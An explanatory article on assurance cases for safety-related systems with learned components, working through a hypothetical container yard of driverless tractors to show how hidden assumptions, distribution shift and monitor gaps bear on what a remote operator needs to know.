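# Operator understanding of assurance cases for machine-learning safety-related systems

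## Assurance cases, learned components and the operator's role

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions behind it, that a system has some required property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Companies write safety cases for railways, aircraft, medical devices and oil platforms, and increasingly for systems in which part of the software has learned its behaviour from data, such as driverless vehicles. Somebody still has to run or supervise such a system once it is in use. That person, who may be a control-room operator, a remote supervisor, a safety driver or a clinician, is the operator. The body that puts the system into use and employs or directs the operators is the operating organisation. (Offshore regulations use "operator" for the company itself, which is a regular source of confusion.)

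Definitions of an assurance case differ slightly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) requires a reasoned and compelling argument that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, use the definition in the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 standard, which requires the assumptions to be explicit. Under both definitions, the argument applies to one use in one setting, so a good safety case for a delivery robot in an office corridor does not support using the same robot in a car park.

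### A small argument, written out

In a hypothetical container yard, six driverless tractors haul trailers between the quay and the container stacks. Each tractor carries cameras, and a person detector, software trained on labelled images, searches the pictures for people on foot. When it finds someone in the tractor's path, the tractor brakes. One remote operator in a control room has six camera feeds and a button that can stop any tractor.

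The tractors are a safety-related system, meaning one whose failure or inaction can contribute to physical harm. The detector is a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Before the tractors start work, the manufacturer and the yard company have to convince an assessor that the tractors stop for people. A ten-line version of their argument might run as follows.

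| Part | Wording in the yard's safety case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | A tractor stops before it reaches a person on foot in its path. |
| Context | The marked lanes of this yard, at up to 15 km/h, by day or under floodlights, without fog or snow. |
| Reasoning step | The detector finds nearly everybody, the brakes then stop the tractor, and the operator catches the few people the detector misses. |
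| Claim 1 | The detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 at a distance of 25 metres. |
| Evidence for claim 1 | One miss in 5,000 recorded encounters in the yard, none of which the developers used in training. |
| Assumption under claim 1 | People in the yard look, to the cameras, like the people in those recordings. |
| Claim 2 | A loaded tractor on wet concrete stops within 12 metres of a stop command. |
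| Evidence for claim 2 | Brake trials. |
| Claim 3 | When the detector misses a person, the operator stops the tractor in time. |
| Evidence for claim 3 | A written procedure and a training record. |

Engineers often draw arguments like this in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. GSN shows a claim (a "goal") as a rectangle, a reasoning step (a "strategy") as a parallelogram, and a reference to an item of evidence (a "solution") as a circle. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and they may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context and assumptions. SCSC point out that a diagram records what its authors assert in a form that other people can challenge, but does not make the argument true.

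An assumption appears in GSN as an oval marked with the letter A and is defined as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim also applies to all of the argument beneath that claim, and need not be repeated there. Dozens of boxes can therefore depend on one small oval near the top of a large diagram, and a reader who starts halfway down may never see it.

Adler and Klaes describe a single reasoning step as a conditional, in which the higher claim is fulfilled if the claims below it are fulfilled and the related assumptions hold. Suppose a crew of contractors comes to work in the yard in long dark rain capes, which nobody wore while the developers were recording. The result of one miss in 5,000 can't be used to predict how often the detector will miss a person in a cape. The brake trials are still valid and the tractors drive as they did the day before,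 but nobody now has grounds for believing the top claim. It may still be true, since the detector might cope well with capes.

Adler and Klaes give an example of the same kind, in which an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat. The argument depends on the assumption that the heat shows through whatever the workers are wearing. No other component can ensure this, so the remedy may be to restrict what they wear. The assumption then becomes a rule for workers, most of whom will never read the engineering document it came from.

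Safety cases originated in the nuclear industry in the 1950s and became a general requirement for British offshore installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that the company running each installation should submit a safety case to the regulator. Under the regulations that followed in 1992, the company writes the case, and the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator, assesses and approves it. *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson) describes this arrangement after its first year.

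The readers of assurance cases have mostly been regulators and assessors. SCSC lists developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities as examples of people whom a clear argument helps. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a more recent guide from the University of York, is for safety engineers, developers and reviewers. Neither list includes the operator who can stop the system.

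### What changes when a component is learned

With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, break that into smaller and more precise requirements, and check the code against each of them. Together, these checks support the overall claim about the program. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes how the link between broad intent and precise requirements becomes much looser in systems that use AI. Engineers can still produce individual pieces of evidence, but these combine less well to support the overall claim.

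People use learned components for tasks that they cannot specify completely. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, observes that anyone who could state the right output for every possible input could probably program the function without machine learning. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that counts as a person, so the designers write a broad requirement, such as "find people in the image", and gather a large number of labelled examples, which serve as the specification.

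Adelard treat the training data as the specification of the system. Dstl say that the data "partially expresses requirements", which seems more accurate because the data and the requirements can differ. Suppose the yard's written requirement covers people crouching beside a trailer wheel, but the training images contain almost none. The detector will then have learned little about detecting them, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading the code.

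Mistakes in a learned component are also hard to fix once found. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a fault in the code and correct it. With a learned component, developers have to change the data or the model and retrain, which can alter its behaviour on any input, including those it used to get right. According to Adelard, predicting the effect of such a change is currently infeasible for all but the simplest models, and eliminating every error is effectively impossible.

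That leaves testing, mostly "black-box" testing, in which engineers feed inputs to the component and check the outputs without being able to follow what happens in between. A learned component's outputs can change abruptly between similar inputs. For example, a detector that finds a person in two similar pictures may miss the same person in a third picture that lies, by any ordinary measure, between them. Adelard conclude that engineers cannot safely infer how the component will behave between their test cases, and that they will never have enough test cases to cover inputs as varied as camera images.

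Testing can give a miss rate. One miss in 5,000 encounters lets a statistician conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below one in 1,000, which is what claim 1 in the yard requires. But the calculation works only if the 5,000 encounters are a fair sample of the encounters still to come. If the mix changes (more capes, more night work, a new kind of trailer that hides people's legs), the result no longer applies to the yard, even though the arithmetic is correct. Engineers call such a change a distribution shift. Conventional software also relies on assumptions about its surroundings, but nearly all the confidence in a learned component comes from tests, which count as evidence only while the conditions of use resemble those of the tests.

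At the strictest level in the functional-safety standards, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes compared this with common image and data classifiers, which they put at one error in every ten to 1,000 cases. Those figures are from 2022 and count single classifications, whereas a tractor's cameras take many pictures of the same person as the tractor approaches. The extra pictures help less than they would if the errors were independent, because a cape that defeats the detector in one frame is quite likely to defeat it in the next.

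In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers have to add to them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. They also point out that when a decision passes from a person to a machine, the person's understanding of the context does not pass with it. A human tractor driver who had never seen a rain cape would still stop for somebody wearing one. In the yard, the remote operator is the only person left in the loop with that kind of understanding.

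### The operator as safeguard and as observer

Claim 3 relies on an operator in the control room to stop the tractor when the detector misses a person. At 15 km/h a tractor covers a little over four metres a second. If the detector misses a person at 25 metres and the tractor needs 12 metres to stop, the operator has 13 metres, or about three seconds, in which to act. Within that time the operator has to be looking at the right one of six screens, realise that the tractor is not braking when it should be, and press the button. With 200 encounters a day, and misses at the limit that claim 1 allows, this would happen only about once every five days.

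Putting a person in the loop is therefore not enough. Adelard give the example of safety drivers in autonomous cars, who are useful only if they can tell that the car is driving unsafely and act in time to stop it or avoid a collision. They add that organisations often install a human as a "liability sink", someone to blame for problems they had little chance of spotting. Participants at the workshop behind *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) wanted evidence that operators can intervene effectively. The yard has no such evidence. A procedure and a training record show that somebody told the operator what to do, but not that an operator can do it in three seconds.

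The operator can also help by noticing when an assumption no longer holds, a role the ten lines don't mention. For example, the contractors in their capes may appear on a screen as they walk through the gate at seven in the morning, when no tractor is near them and the detector has not yet missed anybody. An operator who knows how the capes affect claim 1 has minutes, or perhaps hours, to keep the tractors out of that part of the yard and call somebody who can decide what to do.

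The machine often cannot tell when it has left its operating domain, the conditions under which engineers have argued that it is safe. People who work on road vehicles call this the operational design domain. Hawkins and colleagues call it the operational domain model, and they describe several ways a system can leave it without recognising that it has. In one of their examples, a farm robot's domain includes rain but excludes snow, and heavy rain turns to sleet and then gradually to snow. Sometimes the system has no sensor for the relevant condition and has to use a stand-in, as when a car estimates the intensity of rainfall from the setting of its automatic wipers. The yard's tractors have no sensor, and no obvious stand-in, for clothing unlike the clothing in the recordings, but a person watching the screens can see the difference at a glance.

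An operator who sees a broken assumption may not recognise it. One who has been told only that the tractors stop for people has no reason to connect a rain cape, ordinary clothing on a wet morning, with the detector. Some broken assumptions do not show on a screen at all, so even a well-informed operator would miss them. The operator is also the safeguard, and someone scanning six feeds for a tractor that fails to brake may have little attention left for what people are wearing.

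Engineers already consult operators. Hawkins and colleagues want operators to help check the rules for safe operation during development, because they know the work and the place. This brings operators' knowledge into the safety case. But the guidance covers only the work before deployment, and an assumption can fail on any day afterwards, when the operator would need knowledge from the safety case. A real safety case is far longer than ten lines, and most of it would not change what the operator does. The brake trials, for instance, don't help somebody looking at a screen, but the sentence about what people look like to the cameras might. Researchers still need to establish how much of the argument operators need to know, and whether operators who know it notice trouble sooner, or handle it better, than operators who have only been told that the tractors stop.

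## Assumptions built into a learned component

The yard's ten-line safety case lists one assumption under claim 1, that people in the yard look similar on camera to the people in the recordings. A fuller version would list many more, made at different times by different people, including whoever set the speed limit, whoever marked the people in the training images, and whoever chose the tractor's computer. One way to find these assumptions is to follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component. Engineers who use it write down an argument at each of six stages, from the first requirement to deployment.

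*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the original method. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it and worked through an example, a stop-sign detector for a driverless car. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency brake that protects pedestrians and a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The method mainly covers models that, like the yard's person detector, are trained once on labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

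### Before there is a model

In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the whole system needs from the learned component. The AMLAS template for this stage contains an explicit assumption that the system-level safety analysis has produced the right requirements. Setting numerical requirements involves further assumptions. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and account for how many signs the car will meet. They add assumptions about the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. The result is a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it.

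The yard's 25-metre figure has the same kind of origin. It suits a tractor that travels at 15 km/h and stops within 12 metres. Suppose the yard company raises the limit to 25 km/h to clear a backlog. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the tractor would need roughly 33 metres to stop. A detector that performs exactly as it did in the tests would then detect people too late for the tractor to stop before reaching them.

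Engineers also make assumptions about the operator at this stage. In their 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider any human who provides oversight or a fallback, and to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The performance required of a cancer-screening model, for instance, depends partly on how closely an independent clinician checks its results. If the yard's manufacturer accepted a weaker detector because the operator would be alert, as stated in claim 3, then the operator's alertness is one of the assumptions behind the detector's own requirement.

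Turning a requirement about signs or people into one about video frames involves an assumption about whether errors in different frames are independent. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) describes an aircraft system that detects no-entry signs at airports and confirms a sign if it appears in at least six of 12 successive images. If the chance of a miss is 10 per cent in each image, and the images are independent, the system will fail to confirm a sign about five times in 100,000. But if the detector missed a given sign either in all 12 images or in none, the failure rate would be 10 per cent. Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false. He uses it only to set the requirement, and says that engineers must then verify the system on realistic sequences.

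The next stage is to restate the requirement as something measurable. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, which combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it places them. The model has to reach 0.90 across a list of conditions that includes several levels of rain and fog, different angles of glare, and damaged or partly hidden signs. Domain experts help draw up the list, and the argument depends on the assumption that they have left out nothing important. A single score can also hide differences in how serious mistakes are. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters much less than reading it as 70.

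Under AMLAS, engineers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. The stop-sign example has problems with all four.

- The images come from a different camera, which the engineers judge comparable, and from Germany, so somebody has to find and remove signs that do not exist on British roads.
- There are too few pictures of heavy rain, and the developers fill the gap with synthetic ones.
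- People draw the boxes around the signs by hand, and have to include the whole sign even when something hides part of it.
- Some warning signs about wildlife are so rare that the developers merge them into one class.

Complete data is unattainable for most practical systems. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues count 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment. These alone give 16,856 combinations. Some will have no pictures, and the engineers have to argue that this doesn't matter.

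Labels are usually trusted too much. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of by majority vote. In the yard, suppose the people who labelled the recordings skipped anyone whose legs alone were visible beneath a trailer. The detector would not have been trained to find such people. The test would not have counted them as missed either, because they were not labelled, so the figure of one miss in 5,000 would be unchanged.

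### Choosing, testing and installing the model

Developers rarely train a model from scratch. Paterson and colleagues describe starting from a model already trained for an autonomous truck, assuming the scenes are similar enough for the earlier learning to carry over. The developers then train many candidates, several of which may meet the requirements, and choose one based on how they want to trade missed signs against false detections.

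In a detector, that trade-off is often set by a threshold. The model gives each object it finds a number between 0 and 1, usually called a confidence score, and the system ignores any object that scores below the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues give an example log entry in which developers set a threshold to keep false positives in the development data under a limit. The same threshold may not suit a place where the images are different.

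The score is easy to misread. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that a person is there only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten detections with that score are real, and then only for inputs like those in the check. Developers call such a score calibrated. If the yard takes delivery of head-high orange bollards, the detector might repeatedly give every one of them 0.9. A missed person is a worse problem for the operator, because the screen may show no score at all, rather than a low one that might prompt a second look.

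In the verification stage, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen. The data should be realistic but deliberately include a disproportionate number of difficult cases. Paterson and colleagues add combinations that experts know to be hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also increase the fog until the model no longer meets its requirement. The safety case can then argue that fog in normal operation will stay below that level, which is an assumption about the weather.

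Finally, engineers install the model in the machine. Under AMLAS, they keep a log of deployment assumptions covering the computing hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lightweight version of the software library, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely and may make it less accurate, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also repeat this stage at every update. If five of the yard's tractors receive a new version while the sixth is in the workshop, the operator can't be certain that a test result for the new version applies to the sixth, and can't tell from the camera feeds which tractor has the old version.

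The log should also record the condition of the sensors. Pai's analysis assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and stably mounted, and transmits the scene faithfully. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, include "system health" in the operating domain. Engineers have to specify whether the system should work only when every part is sound, or also with a worn part or a failed sensor. A tractor with grease on its camera lens can be outside its operating domain even when its surroundings are normal.

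For the yard, the six stages might produce the following catalogue, which is certainly incomplete.

| Stage | Assumption in the yard | How it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Tractors keep to 15 km/h and stop within 12 metres. | The company raises the speed limit, or the brakes wear. |
| Scoping | The operator catches the people whom the detector misses. | The company gives the operator more tractors to watch. |
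| Requirements | Engineers have listed every condition that affects the detector. | Clothing affects it and is not on the list. |
| Data | The recordings show people as they appear in the yard. | Contractors arrive in rain capes. |
| Data | The labels mark everybody in the pictures. | Labellers skipped people of whom only the legs showed. |
| Model choice | The threshold suits the yard's pictures. | New floodlights lower the scores of real people. |
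| Model choice | A confidence score means what it meant in testing. | Bollards score as highly as people. |
| Verification | The mix of encounters in the test matches the mix in use. | Repair work brings more people who crouch. |
| Deployment | Cameras are clean, calibrated and firmly mounted. | A lens is greasy, or a trailer door knocks a camera. |
| Deployment | Every tractor runs the version that engineers tested. | One tractor misses an update. |

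Most of these assumptions can hold one day and fail the next. The assumption about labels was already either true or false before the tractors arrived, so operators will never see it change. The manufacturer has to deal with it, and there is little reason to make operators remember it.

### How often each kind of input occurs

The assumption about the mix of encounters can fail even if nothing new appears in the yard. According to Kaakai and colleagues, a description of an operating domain should give the relevant quantities, the range each may take and, where it matters, how often different values occur over a period. The yard's safety case gives only ranges: day or floodlights, up to 15 km/h, no fog or snow. Those ranges cover both a yard where everybody walks upright in the sun and one where everybody is kneeling behind a wheel at night.

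A change in how often each kind of input occurs is a distribution shift, which the statistical guarantees of learning theory do not cover, as Dietterich (2025) notes in lecture slides. Pai's account of failure probability shows why frequency matters so much. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so there is nothing random about the detector itself. Its miss rate is the combined probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong, and that depends on what turns up in front of the camera. If engineers group the inputs into conditions, the calculation becomes:

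**overall miss rate = sum over conditions of (share of encounters × miss rate in that condition)**

Suppose somebody knew the true figures for the yard. The table applies the formula to an ordinary week and then to a week when mechanics are repairing trailers in the lanes.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share, ordinary week | Contribution | Share, repair week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
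| Upright people by day | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% | 81% | 0.008% |
| People under floodlights | 0.1% | 9% | 0.009% | 9% | 0.009% |
| Crouching or half-hidden people | 5% | 1% | 0.050% | 10% | 0.500% |
| **Overall** | | | **0.068%** | | **0.52%** |

In the ordinary week, the detector meets claim 1, which allows a miss rate of 0.1 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of its misses come from the one per cent of encounters in which somebody is crouching or half hidden. In the repair week, the overall miss rate is more than seven times as high and five times the limit, although the model is the same and there is no new kind of input. At 200 encounters a day, the operator would have to catch about one missed person a day instead of one a week. The detector would also fail to meet the claim if the number of crouching or half-hidden people rose from two a day to four, which would raise the overall rate to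 0.12 per cent.

Real developers would know less than this. In 5,000 recorded encounters, about 50 people would have been crouching or half hidden. Even if the single miss was one of those 50, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9 per cent in that condition. The test can therefore support claim 1 for the yard as it was, but it leaves the miss rate for crouching or half-hidden people, the most dangerous in the table, almost unknown.

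Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7 per cent, which both testers could have found by weighting their results for cats and dogs in that ratio. The same correction matters for AMLAS, because a test set that deliberately contains extra difficult cases does not directly give the miss rate in use.

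Clinicians can also face this problem with models that don't use cameras. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, which are highly sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria. These criteria vary with demand and capacity. When beds run short and a hospital admits only the sickest patients, each patient may be of a kind found in the data, but the mix of patients no longer matches it.

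One remedy is to require a low miss rate in each condition separately, so that no change in the mix could push the overall rate over the limit. The yard's detector would fail that requirement. A better detector might pass, but proving it would be slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate for crouching or half-hidden people is below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 such encounters without a miss. At two a day, that would take over four years. Actors could provide the encounters faster, but engineers would have to assume that the actors look the same to the detector as people crouching at work, for example to mend a trailer.

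Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every combination of conditions in the operating domain and drawing test cases in those proportions. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate was about the same throughout each one. "Crouching or half-hidden" would need further division, since a person kneeling in the open may be much easier to detect than one partly hidden behind a wheel. Wiesbrock concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is better than none. That seems right, provided that somebody notices when the frequencies change. Pai warns that a miss rate is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, so engineers need to say how long they expect it to remain stable.

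### The domain people describe and the domain the model has learned

Somebody has to choose the conditions that go into the formula, and a person looking at the yard would naturally choose ones like "by day", "under floodlights" and "crouching". Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a learned model may divide up the conditions quite differently. Standards for autonomous systems increasingly require a detailed description of the operating domain, which people write in terms of roads, weather and other road users. But a model works on arrays of numbers, and nobody has written down the domain of inputs on which it performs well, which may have different boundaries from the one people describe.

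For conventional equipment, they say, the human description is adequate. Engineers can build a part to work within a range of temperatures, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature is outside it. The operator also understands the surroundings in broadly the same way as the designers, and can act when something is wrong. With a learned component, conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog or rain, are not necessarily difficult for the model, and the model may fail in conditions that look easy.

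The paper offers two brief examples as evidence. In the first, a widely used detector labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. The second is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost information about the person's path and did not warn the distracted safety driver. These cases show that a model can fail on something a person would recognise, but not how often the two domains differ or by how much.

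Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design the system. They then want engineers to examine the trained model, find where it actually performs well and badly, and describe the results in terms a safety analyst can use. The analyst could then look for protection elsewhere in the system, and developers would retrain the model only when a gap was dangerous and nothing else dealt with it better. In Ryan and McDermid's view, collecting ever more data would fill a few more holes in the human description at a possibly disproportionate cost, and could give false confidence.

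Ryan and McDermid list several obstacles. It is hard to translate numbers into real-world conditions, and to decide whether it matters when a model leaves its domain for a single frame. Each round of retraining may also move the edges of the domain and make the previous analysis out of date. They write that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

More recent work supports the premise better than the remedy. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, notes that the limits engineers set for a whole system do not always match the limits in the data that matter to its learned parts. The fog test that Paterson and colleagues describe is a small step towards interrogation, since it measures how much fog the model can tolerate. But a test of this kind can only reveal weaknesses along dimensions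 that somebody thought to vary, and the difficult cases in the same test set still come partly from what human drivers find hard.

Kaakai and colleagues call an input a "novelty" when it lies inside the operating domain as written but would lie outside it if the description had included one more quantity. In their example, engineers describe an aircraft's take-off by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) but leave out air temperature. In warmer air the Mach number is lower, so the model receives an ordinary-looking input and gives an answer that suits a different situation. Automatic monitoring may not catch this, because engineers who knew how to detect the problem would have included the missing quantity in the description.

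A contractor in a rain cape on a clear day could be a novelty in this sense, because the yard's safety case does not cover clothing. The operator can see the cape but cannot judge by eye whether it affects the detector, and intuition may make the operator too worried or too relaxed. On a wet night, when people are hard to make out on the screens, the operator may watch every tractor anxiously although the detector is working well. On a bright afternoon the operator may relax, although the detector misses a mechanic kneeling beside a wheel, in plain view on the screen, one time in 20. The operator cannot learn that rate from experience of watching the yard and has to get it from the people who tested the model.

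## Deciding what operators must know from the assurance case

The people who built and tested the yard's detector could tell the remote operator about its miss rates, its threshold, its training data and at least ten assumptions. The operator has six screens to watch and can use very little of this. A safety engineer can pick out the useful part in four steps:

1. Mark every claim that depends on something an operator does.
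2. Mark every assumption that an operator could see broken.
3. Cross out the assumptions that a monitor or another component fully covers. (A monitor is a separate function that checks inputs, internal state or outputs during use, and warns or intervenes.)
4. For each item left, write down what would break it, how that would look, who would see it and what that person should do.

The result is the operator brief, a short document for the control room.

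### Claims that depend on the operator

Claim 3 is easy to mark because it mentions the operator. Other parts of the safety case depend on people without naming them. For example, the yard's case covers lanes "without fog or snow", but its ten lines include no way to stop the tractors when fog comes in. The camera lenses stay clean only if somebody wipes them. An engineer can find these hidden claims by asking of each line who would have to do something for it to stay true.

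For each claim, the engineers should then write down what they expect the operator to see, how much time the operator will have to respond and what the operator will do. They should also show these expectations to the operators, which Boeing did not do with the 737 MAX.

MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, was conventional software rather than machine learning. It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and it acted on a reading from only one of two sensors. Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS did this by mistake, pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the controls and follow a procedure they already knew. A 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the tail surface alone, without simulating the sensor fault, which would also have set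 off several other warnings. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated MCAS repeatedly on two flights while the crews were also dealing with a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots did not know that the safety assessment relied on their reaction to it. In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's accident investigators listed this lack of guidance as a contributing factor. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

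Telling the pilots about the assumption would not have made it true. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin after the first crash, and the second crash still happened four months later. But pilots who had seen the assumption in writing could have disputed it before the aircraft entered service. The yard's operator should likewise see claim 3, including the three-second figure. Anyone who has tried watching six screens for an hour is likely to object, and the engineers should treat the objection as evidence against the claim.

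### Assumptions that nothing else covers

Adler and Klaes, working in the German project ExamAI, propose building an assurance case in modules, one for each component. Each module contains a guarantee and the demands that guarantee depends on. The module for the yard's detector might contain a guarantee of a certain miss rate and a demand for sharp pictures, while the camera's module contains a guarantee of sharp pictures and a demand for a clean lens. The manufacturer checks whether each demand has a matching guarantee. Any demand that no component can meet becomes a limit on how people may use the system, like the rule about clothing in their infrared example.

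In Adler and Klaes's scheme, the supplier makes claims about a component, the manufacturer about the intended use of the whole system, and the operating company about its use at one site. A leftover demand that starts with the detector's supplier therefore passes through the manufacturer and the operating company before it reaches the control room. Suppliers may also want to hide the inside of a module to protect their intellectual property. Adler and Klaes recognise that this conflicts with safety, since outsiders might find flaws that the supplier missed. The yard company can manage without seeing how the detector works, but it needs a complete list of the demands that nobody else has met.

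Even then, an instruction to operators is a poor first choice. Adler and Klaes explain that under EN ISO 12100, a machinery safety standard, designers should first remove the hazard, then add technical protection, and only then rely on information for users. The yard company could give contractors close-fitting waterproofs at the gate and refuse entry to anyone in a cape. This would prevent most cases, but a visiting lorry driver might get out of the cab in a poncho, so the operator would still need to know about the problem.

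In the third step, the existence of a monitor does not by itself justify crossing out an assumption, because monitors of learned components often have gaps, as Adelard explain. A monitor of the environment works well if the condition is a single measurable quantity. For example, a visibility meter on a mast can detect fog and stop all six tractors. The assumption that people look like those in the recordings cannot be measured this way, so a monitor for it would itself have to learn from the recordings and would have many of the same weaknesses as the detector. Adelard advise against relying heavily on such monitors at present.

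A monitor can also check the model's own confidence, but this is not an independent check because the confidence value usually comes from the same model. Another option is for the monitor to limit what the machine does. A speed limiter will hold a tractor to 15 km/h regardless of the detector's output, but it cannot determine whether the detector has missed somebody.

Adler and Klaes also suggest attaching measurements, called safety performance indicators, to assumptions after deployment. For example, engineers might review a sample of the yard's video each month and count the people who were crouching. That would show a slow change in the yard's work, but the assumption about crouching people can fail in a morning. A monitor fully covers an assumption only if it detects, in time, every way the assumption could fail and acts without waiting for a person. If it only sounds an alarm, the operator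 still has to know what the alarm means.

For the yard, the decisions might look like this.

| Assumption | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is no fog or falling snow. | Cross out | The visibility meter stops the tractors. |
| Tractors keep to 15 km/h. | Cross out | A limiter enforces it, and the yard company can't change the setting. |
| Every tractor runs the tested version. | Cross out | A tractor with any other version will not start. |
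| The labels mark everybody in the training pictures. | Cross out | No operator could see this broken. The manufacturer has to check it. |
| The threshold suits the lighting. | Give to someone else | Whoever orders new floodlights must consult the manufacturer first. |
| There is no snow lying in the lanes. | Give to someone else | The shift manager inspects the lanes before starting the tractors. |
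| People look like those in the recordings. | Keep | No dependable monitor exists, and the operator can see clothing. |
| Few people crouch or are half hidden. | Keep | The monthly count is too slow. |
| Cameras are clean and firmly mounted. | Keep | A self-test finds a dead camera but not a greasy lens. |
| The operator can watch every tractor. | Keep | Only the operator knows how busy the control room is. |

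An assumption can move from one group to another. If the manufacturer later removes the visibility meter, fog goes back on the operator's list, and somebody has to tell the operator.

### The brief for the container yard

Four items are left, and each becomes one line of the brief.

| What the yard relies on | What breaks it, and how it looks | Who sees it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot look like those in the test recordings. | Capes, ponchos or large loads hide people's arms and legs. | Gate staff first, then the operator | Gate staff hold the people at the gate and radio the operator. If they are already inside, the operator stops the tractors near them and calls the duty engineer. |
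| Few people crouch or are half hidden in the lanes. | Somebody is mending a trailer or picking up spilled cargo. | The repair crew before they start, or the operator | Stop every tractor in that lane until the people have left it. |
| Every camera gives a clear picture from its usual position. | The picture is smeared or blurred, or the horizon tilts. | The operator | Stop that tractor and call maintenance. |
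| The operator can watch all six tractors. | The company adds a seventh tractor, a phone call drags on, or the operator is tired. | The operator | Stop any tractor you cannot watch, then ask for help. |

The column for who sees the problem is easy to leave out, but it changes the instructions because other people may notice a problem before the operator does. Gate staff will see someone in a cape minutes before the operator does, and a repair crew knows about a repair before anyone kneels to do it. Both groups need the parts of the brief that apply to them as much as the operator does, even though they don't supervise a tractor.

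The second line of the brief is the most disruptive to follow. In the repair week, about 20 people a day crouch or are half hidden, ten times the usual number. Closing a lane for a whole repair is simpler than stopping a tractor 20 times, but it delays containers. The company has to accept that delay when it approves the brief, or operators will learn not to follow the line.

The fourth line is not enough to support claim 3, because an operator who follows it perfectly still has only about three seconds to act. The company could gain more by slowing the tractors down. At 10 km/h a tractor needs a little over 5 metres to stop instead of 12, and it covers the remaining distance more slowly, so the operator would have about seven seconds. Writing the brief can reveal a problem with a claim that only a different design will fix.

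### Different arguments, different knowledge

The yard argues that somebody or something will catch the detector's failures. Adelard describe two other ways to justify a component that will sometimes fail. Engineers can show that the failures are harmless, or that the component removes a greater risk than it adds. Operators need to know different things for each argument.

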